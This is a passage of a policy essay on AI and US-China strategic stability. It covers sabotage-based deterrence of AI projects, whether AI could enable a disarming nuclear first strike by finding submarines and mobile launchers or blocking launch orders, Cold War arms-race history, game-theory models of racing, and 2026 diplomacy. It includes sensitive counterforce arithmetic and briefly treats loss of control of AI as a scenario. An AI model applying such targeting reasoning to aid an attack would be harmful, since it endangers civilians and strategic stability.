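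Even a cyberattack on an American AI project might be too dangerous for China. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected them to make that choice, China's threat to attack would not deter the United States.

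The RAND commentary also criticises MAIM as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the country seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They accept that few people see AI research as a serious provocation today, but expect this to change once governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

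Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these two. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

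If they are right, the threat would be least believable early on, when sabotage would have the most time to work, and a government might not be frightened enough to act until it was too late.

The leading country could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI systems, and using hardware that prevents systems from having certain capabilities. Delaney doubts that any such promise could bind a country after it had gained a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it.

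Delaney has also estimated how likely the MAIM dynamic is to occur, using three premises:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

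Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 percent. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If each premise were 80 percent likely, the result would be 51 percent, and at 50 percent each it would be 12.5 percent. The United States would hardly have called destruction "assured" in the 1960s if it had thought its deterrent had a one-in-four chance of working.

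### How the rival's defences change the standard

The effort needed to disable a rival's AI project depends on how well the rival defends itself, so this standard is less absolute than it first appears, even though a state can meet it without having the best AI. Several proposals published in 2026 recommend better defences.

Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and protect its AI systems so that nobody could disable them in a first strike. Washington would also promise not to attack China's AI in return for similar restraint. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit.

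In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War and propose making the American AI industry more resilient to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion against American AI. The strategy would combine a detailed, largely classified plan with a shorter public warning that leaves some details vague.

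Each of these proposals would make MAIM harder to carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage heavy protection for that reason. They argue that if a country hides and hardens its project while refusing to negotiate, it reveals its hostile intentions. But a company may want strong security for ordinary reasons, such as keeping criminals from stealing its models, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists. It would be difficult to build defences that stop thieves without also stopping foreign saboteurs.

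Under the contest formula with m = 2, better defences could quickly change the result. An attacker that puts in three times the defender's effort has a 90 percent chance of disabling each site, because 3² / (3² + 1²) = 9/10, and a 35 percent chance of disabling ten independent sites. If the defender doubles its effort, the attacker's chance falls to 69 percent at each site and about 2.5 percent against all ten, and the attacker has to double its own effort to restore its original odds.

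A country's rank in AI also matters more than the standard suggests. As AI takes over more of the work of finding and fixing software flaws, the country with the best models can repair its systems first. A country far behind might then lose its ability to interfere just when it had the most reason to use it. The RAND commentary describes an extreme case in which a state reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks and can then block any attack.

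Gan's model gives another reason to think that the standard is relative. A country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The leader would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. How fast a response must be therefore depends on how many chips the rival has.

Physical attacks depend less on having better AI, since a country can threaten a large building with missiles without having the best models. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The weaker country would have no less escalatory options left and would have to choose between accepting its rival's dominance and attacking the homeland of a nuclear power.

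## Surviving nuclear retaliation as the measure

By this measure, a nuclear-armed state has enough AI when no rival's AI can take away its ability to retaliate. Such a state may be safe even if it can't stop a rival's AI project. Because the measure concerns an outcome, a state with few chips and modest AI test scores could meet it.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that as long as a country can devastate an attacker, even a much stronger rival has to limit its demands. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet have struggled to make it give way on anything it cares about. If AI removed the threat of retaliation, that restraint would disappear.

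### The retaliation condition

A state meets the standard if:

warheads × share surviving a first strike × share penetrating defences ≥ warheads needed to deter

This is McNamara's calculation without the alert rate and reliability. Suppose that a state owns 400 warheads, half would survive a first strike, and 90 percent of the survivors would get through:

400 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 180

If a rival's AI cuts the two shares to 0.1 and 0.5, only 20 remain:

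400 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 20

The survival share is an average across weapons protected in different ways. The table divides the same hypothetical force into 200 warheads in silos, 100 on mobile launchers and 100 on submarines.

| Case | Silos surviving | Mobile launchers surviving | Submarines surviving | Surviving warheads | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 70% | 90% | 200 | 180 |
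| Rival can find mobile launchers | 20% | 10% | 90% | 140 | 126 |
| Rival can also find submarines and delay launch orders | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40 | 36 |
| Rival also improves its missile defences | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40 | 20 |

If this state loses its mobile launchers, its deliverable warheads fall by less than a third, because its submarines survive. The number falls much further when the rival can find the submarines too.

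Whether 20 warheads are enough depends on what deters the rival, and Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. The US government has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way might be bolder against a rival with 20 deliverable warheads than against one with 180.

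### The capabilities-gap argument

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued in June that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

1. Prevent *launch on warning*, in which the defender fires its missiles before the attacker's warheads land.
2. Find and destroy all the submarines within minutes.
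3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the *nuclear taboo*, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale thinks that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. The argument uses the *cost-exchange ratio*:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of countering one more weapon / cost of that weapon

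If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country that relies on interceptors will lose the spending race. Pimpale suggests that the interceptor might cost $100,000 if AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork. The ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost would then fall from 10 to 0.1, and a country that struck first could afford to intercept the remaining missiles.

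That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but the article forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only bring the ratio to 1. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by half to about two-thirds. For a tenfold fall, the remaining production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

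Pimpale expects some of that saving to come from components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings that large are harder to imagine for fuel or for the technicians who assemble rockets, and the forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

### Finding submarines

Pimpale proposes searching the oceans with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect a submarine's surface wake, and with lasers that can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might discover better superconductors, which would make magnetic sensors more sensitive to steel hulls.

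Pruet and colleagues also ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had first deployed. This is a thought experiment, and they avoid predicting when such advances might come.

Severe physical limits make submarines hard to find. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. Drones could search more closely, but most cannot operate for long, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to cover even part of the ocean.

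Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only the use of AI to analyse sounds picked up by passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can also use new sensors and drones to protect their submarines. This should help Russia and China most, since their submarines generally stay closer to home.

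A forecast measured in decades is less reassuring if AI speeds up research. At ten times the usual rate, 20 years of research would take two. But faster research would not make seawater transparent. A navy would also still have to build the sensors and place some of them in waters that its rival patrols.

History gives some support to both views. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, which shows that part of a deterrent can be vulnerable for years. Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never large enough for the United States to destroy every Soviet weapon at once, but many Americans in the 1980s believed it was close. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret government study from 1983, which found that,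 under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

An attacker has to destroy every submarine, because a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads. If four are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is about 19 percent.

### Finding mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, so engineers have pictures with which to train image-recognition software. The attacker would not need an exact position, because it could bombard the whole area that a launcher could have reached since the last sighting:

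area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

A launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour and has been out of sight for 15 minutes could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres. If one warhead covers 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least seven. If AI cuts the gap between sightings to five minutes, the area shrinks to 35 square kilometres and one warhead is enough. If the launcher then doubles its speed, the area grows to 140 square kilometres and the attacker needs three. Roads and terrain would reduce all these areas.

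*Hide and Seek*, an MIT study, found that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures such as netting, tunnels and decoys could defeat the system, and some are already available. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier research greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because it assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly.

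The Cipher Brief is less reassuring about newer systems that combine radar with optical images. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and optical images help identify what it detects, so crews have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once.

An attacker might not have to track the launchers. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons, where an enemy knows their location, so only a few submarines would be hard to find. The survival share therefore depends on how a country deploys its launchers in peacetime as well as on its rival's AI. China could raise its share by keeping some launchers on the move, but this would cause more wear and more accidents.

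### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence lowers the share of surviving warheads that get through. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, and by Pimpale's figures each has a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired one at each incoming warhead, it would stop about 24.

President Trump's Golden Dome programme would add interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with broadly the intended capabilities would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its 7,800 orbiting interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the system would probably still fail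 to stop an all-out attack.

So few of the 7,800 would be useful because satellites keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled how many a defender would need. An interceptor has to arrive before the missile's engines stop, so its reach is:

reach = interceptor speed × (missile burn time − release time)

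The release time is what the defender needs to detect the launch and fire. For missiles that take off close together, the number of interceptors in orbit for each missile is roughly:

area the satellites cover / (π × reach²)

The table uses this simplified version for interceptors that travel at four kilometres a second and cover latitudes up to North Korea's northern edge, an area of about 347 million square kilometres. Stein and colleagues estimate that the missiles in China's new silos burn for perhaps 190 seconds. The missile that burns for 100 seconds is hypothetical.

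| Missile burn time | Release time | Reach | Interceptors in orbit per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 640 km | 270 |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 700 km | 230 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 280 km | 1,400 |
| 100 seconds | 15 seconds | 340 km | 960 |

AI could shorten the release time. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed by between a sixth and a third. But it would leave almost no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. An opponent that switched to the faster-burning missile would multiply the number of interceptors needed by four or five.

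Cheaper production would help the defender more. Each missile that China added to a silo field would require about 270 more interceptors. At $1.3 million each, a price that Stein and colleagues think is unlikely to be achieved, these would cost about $350 million before launch costs. The defender would also have to replace about a fifth of them every year. A tenfold saving would bring the initial cost to $35 million, which might be close to the price of the missile. Cheaper production could therefore conceivably change the cost-exchange ratio as Pimpale foresees.

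But China could also attack the interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons used to destroy them. The anti-satellite weapons that China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed. Cheaper options include blinding the sensors with lasers and launching unarmed missiles to use up the interceptors. A country could also bypass missile defences altogether, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, for this purpose.

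Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the formula above, that would be enough to have an interceptor within reach of each of about 370 Chinese missiles launched together, or about 70 if the missiles burned for only 100 seconds. That leaves little margin against a full arsenal. But far fewer missiles would remain after a successful first strike, and a defence might stop the last ten even if 300 would overwhelm it.

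### Blocking the order to launch

An attacker that can't destroy every weapon might still prevent or delay the order to fire. Delay would be a realistic aim. The most plausible method is AI-assisted hacking, which Winter-Levy considers the hardest part of the problem to assess. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system, but thinks it could confuse or delay one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that killing a country's leaders would slow its response by minutes or hours.

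A delay matters most for silos, whose missiles must launch before the attacker's warheads arrive, and less for submarines, whose crews can wait much longer for an order. Pimpale estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. By these estimates, a government could lose its silos even if its communications worked perfectly.

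Governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership.

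The attacker also could not rehearse on the rival's real nuclear network, because testing malicious software there might look like the start of a war. Engineers would have to test it on a model built from incomplete intelligence.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Pimpale estimates that a country could become able to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The rival would develop countermeasures, but the leader's better AI would let it overcome each one faster than the rival could devise the next.

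Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the relative speed of the two sides is critical, but they think the defender has the easier task. Nets, decoys and faster trucks do not require advanced AI. A rival would also notice thousands of new satellites or a network of sensors in the ocean, and would have years to prepare. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) adds that the technologies that help an attacker find weapons may also help a defender detect an attack, communicate and deceive the attacker.

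Software is the exception. If the United States became much better at finding launchers in images it already collects, China would see nothing new and might not know it needed more decoys. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress in AI could create such periods of vulnerability.

Even then, a leader would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation that nobody could test. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's conclusion that it had located every Chinese weapon. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly for moral and political reasons. Pimpale replies that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and that a country with an obvious ability to disarm its rival might get its way without attacking.

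The technical evidence favours the sceptics, especially on submarines, which could preserve the ability to retaliate even without other nuclear forces. It is less reassuring for a country that keeps few submarines at sea. The sceptics also have to reason mainly from known technologies, and Pruet and colleagues found that expert opinion on how far AI will accelerate science was too divided to support numerical estimates.

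### What the measure allows and leaves out

Two rivals can both meet the retaliation condition, just as both can meet the sabotage standard, so neither has to be ahead in AI. The number of warheads needed to deter stays fairly steady as AI improves, because better models do not change what a warhead does to a city. But governments would have to keep re-estimating the two shares.

A state can also restore its position without better AI. In the earlier example, 20 warheads got through. To get 180 through again by building more of the same mix, the state would need 3,600 warheads in total. If quieter submarines raised the submarines' survival share back to 90 percent, 60 of the original 400 warheads would get through. Moving 100 of the 400 from silos to those submarines would raise the number that get through to 100.

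Inspectors could not check the condition directly, as with the 400 delivered warheads of the 1960s, but they could count some of the things that threaten it. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, though the country in the lead would have little reason to accept them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by limiting American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years. A similar treaty could cover interceptors in orbit but would miss improvements in image-analysis software.

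Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they can't use this standard to decide how much AI is enough. Some could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, if they trusted it to risk its own cities for them. Nuclear powers also face harms too small to justify nuclear retaliation, such as the theft of industrial secrets or repeated cyberattacks on hospitals. A state could meet the standard for decades while a rival with better AI steadily weakened its economy. The threat of retaliation also wouldn't restrain an AI system that its developers no longer controlled.

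Cautious planners would also struggle to be sure they met the condition. Suppose a state needs to deliver 100 warheads but knows only that its survival share is between 0.1 and 0.5 and its penetration share is between 0.5 and 0.9. It would need 223 warheads on the best assumptions and 2,000 on the worst. Secret progress in a rival's AI would widen that range, and the state could not narrow it by testing.

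A defender with 400 warheads may fear that only 20 would get through, while an attacker facing the same uncertainty has to plan for as many as 180. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that this uncertainty could discourage a first strike even as it encourages an arms race. A defender that gives junior commanders the authority to launch, or prepares to fire on the first warning, makes its retaliation harder to prevent but also makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

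## Why rivals keep comparing themselves

By about 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough nuclear weapons to meet McNamara's test, since each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Yet both kept adding strategic warheads for most of the next two decades, and much of the debate in Washington was about which side was ahead.

*Relative-advantage reasoning* means judging one's safety by the rival's position. A government that thinks this way may reject an arrangement that leaves both countries safe because the rival would gain more from it. Nixon's third criterion, which compared the damage each side could do, was an early official example. If governments think about AI this way, they might keep competing even when both can retaliate against any attack.

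### Whether nuclear superiority matters

The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the number of bombs each side had would soon stop mattering. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, it would make little difference that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this view in the 1980s, arguing that extra weapons could not bring victory because neither superpower could protect its cities. He thought the outcome of a crisis would depend on how much each side cared and how much risk it would take.

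Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first arms limits, disagreed. He warned in 1976 that the Soviet Union might one day destroy most American land-based missiles with only part of its own force. An American president could then either give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. On this view, a Soviet advantage could decide a crisis even if nobody fired a missile.

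The historical evidence is mixed. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that in crises between nuclear powers, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons did little to help states force others to meet explicit demands. There have been few nuclear crises, and the side with more warheads often had other advantages.

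Some officials accepted that extra warheads had little military use but feared that allies and rivals would see a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness. That argument sets no limit on the size of an arsenal, because people can judge strength by any visible number, and a country ahead in warheads may still be behind in launchers.

### How the absolute standard eroded

The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700. The United States had more than twice as many warheads and about three times as many long-range bombers, neither of which the agreement limited. Its ability to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation was not in doubt.

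Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal launcher numbers anyway. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted his amendment asking that no future treaty limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the same limit for each side, 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. That figure was close to what each side already had, and neither government had derived it from an estimate of what deterrence required.

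The Pentagon's term for the new standard was "essential equivalence". Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Jimmy Carter, defined it to mean that American forces must not be inferior to Soviet forces or be seen as inferior. Analysts could calculate how many warheads would survive an attack, but not how the arsenal would look to a foreign government.

Planning to fight a nuclear war also returned to official policy. In 1974 Nixon ordered more options for limited strikes, and in 1980 Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on attacking Soviet military forces and leaders. American war plans had always included many military targets, but officials now used those targets to justify the size of the force, so the number of warheads required grew with the Soviet arsenal. If destroying a missile silo takes two warheads, the United States needs 200 more warheads when the Soviets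 build 100 more silos.

### Separating technology from politics

One way to separate the causes is to check whether a rival's gain reduced the number of warheads the other side could land in retaliation. If it did, the other side had a technical reason to respond.

Greater missile accuracy passes this test. A warhead's ability to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to:

yield^(2/3) / (miss distance)²

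Halving a warhead's miss distance helps it destroy a silo as much as multiplying its yield by eight. A single missile with ten accurate warheads could threaten five silos. By the late 1970s Soviet missiles were a real danger to American silos but much less of a threat to submarines, which carried about half of American strategic warheads.

Jackson's complaint fails the test because the United States could still retaliate despite the extra Soviet launchers of 1972. His amendment was a political response to launcher counts, which voters and senators could easily compare.

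Sometimes the gap was imaginary. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States later built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think China will win if the United States slows down on AI misread Beijing's capabilities.

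The same test is harder to apply to AI. A Chinese model that beats American ones at coding does not endanger any submarines, but the research behind it might later help China find them. Extra missile launchers could never have done that. So a government has better reason to worry about a rival's general lead in AI than Jackson had to worry about launchers.

### Permanent second place

US and Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest for rank. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" and the call in China's latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. According to *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, 2026), Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears that doing so would leave it further behind.

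This is a serious obstacle to pacing, since a common speed limit preserves the existing ranking. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in October that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

A trade threat could change China's calculation if the losses were larger than what China expected to gain by racing, and if China believed that Washington would accept the cost to American companies and consumers. China could respond in kind, for example by withholding rare-earth minerals, since it refines most of the world's supply. A threat would also make refusing more damaging without making second place any more acceptable. Even if China agreed to a limit, it might later abandon it, as Japan left the naval treaty of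 1922 once it thought it could do better.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes the opposite view, that safety talks should be insulated from economic competition. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, has already warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A threat to cut trade would strengthen that suspicion.

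The Cold War precedent may not reassure Chinese officials either. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. The remark comes from one unnamed person, but it suggests that some people in Beijing associate arms control with losing.

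Before proposing the trade threat, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that evenly matched rivals should want to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running may make sense for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning, but two runners who both start at the beginning would do better to cancel the race.

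They accept that an AI race has no fixed end and that a bigger lead may bring a bigger prize. In their example, an AI that is 5 percent better makes a country 5 percent more likely to win a war, and one that is 10 percent better makes it 20 percent more likely. The second 5 percent improvement adds three times as much as the first, so the country already ahead has the most to gain by continuing, while rivals who are level with each other gain little.

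The standard contest formula gives a different answer. With m = 2, a country that adds 10 percent to its forces raises its chance of winning by almost five percentage points if the two sides are level, but only about three if it already has twice its rival's forces. On that assumption, close rivals have the strongest reason to race. Nobody has enough evidence to choose between the two assumptions for AI. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, their argument applies less well to a United States with about nine times China's computing power.

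### When restraint is rational

Analysts use two games to describe the choice of whether to race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), prefer the *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone does best by cooperating, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by going after a rabbit.

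A small model shows how beliefs about AI turn one game into the other. The numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or race, and that the outcomes have these values:

- If both hold back, each gets 4 from safer AI.
- A country that achieves dominance gets 10, and the country it dominates gets −10.
- If the AI escapes control, both get −20.

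Let p be the chance of losing control if one country races alone. If both race, they take more risks and the chance doubles to 2p. When nobody loses control, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out. The average payoffs are:

racing alone = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

holding back alone = −10(1 − p) − 20p = −10 − 10p

both racing = −20 × 2p = −40p

If p is 10 percent, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

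| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | −11, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, −11 | −4, −4 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, so it races. It gets 7 rather than 4 if China holds back, and −4 rather than −11 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up with −4.

If p is 30 percent, the result is a stag hunt.

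| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | −13, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, −13 | −12, −12 |

Racing while the rival holds back is now worse for a country than mutual restraint, because the winner is too likely to lose control of the AI it has built. But a country that expects its rival to race still slightly prefers to race too.

A country's choice also depends on how much it believes dominance is worth. The next table adds a case in which dominance is worth 5 and being dominated is worth −5. The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

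| Chance of losing control if one races | Value of dominance | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 10% | 5 | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 30% | 10 | Stag hunt | 25% |
| 40% | 10 | Each holds back whatever the other does | None |

With a prize of 10, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p reaches 20 percent. Above 33 percent, a country is better off holding back even if its rival races.

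The advantage from winning the AI race may well be smaller than many strategists assume. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can and will reproduce advanced systems. It cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. But even a few months' lead could be valuable if AI were speeding up its own development, so this argument is strongest if progress stays gradual.

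In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in November that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That can be true in a stag hunt if each trusts the other enough, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can punish cheating in later rounds, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the first example above, a country that expects its rival to answer cheating by racing from then on should hold back if each round has at least a 27 percent chance of being followed by another. But if a single successful breakout settled the contest, the loser would have no later round in which to respond.

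Either way, each government needs to know what the other is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that each side's restraint depends on being confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence without trust. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that they can verify and independent auditors can check. Current tools allow some of this verification, mainly by counting chips and stationing inspectors.

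Relative-advantage reasoning makes all of this harder. Suppose that each country also values the difference between its own outcome and its rival's:

value = own payoff + w × (own payoff − rival's payoff)

In the stag hunt with p at 30 percent, racing alone gives a country 1 and its rival −13, a difference of 14. If the country gives that difference a weight of w, racing alone is worth 1 + 14w to it, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. When w is above about 0.21, racing alone is worth more than restraint, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that cared about its relative position only a quarter as much as its own outcome would break an agreement that was good for both countries.

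The two governments also have to agree that racing is dangerous. If Washington puts the danger at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 30 percent, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too if it expects Washington to.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

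Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced more detail. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list gives figures for some other items, such as tariff reductions ($30 billion), but none for AI.

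The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese version calls it AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that SI is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to agree on what the word covered.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Benton, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders had discussed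 superintelligence without defining it (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

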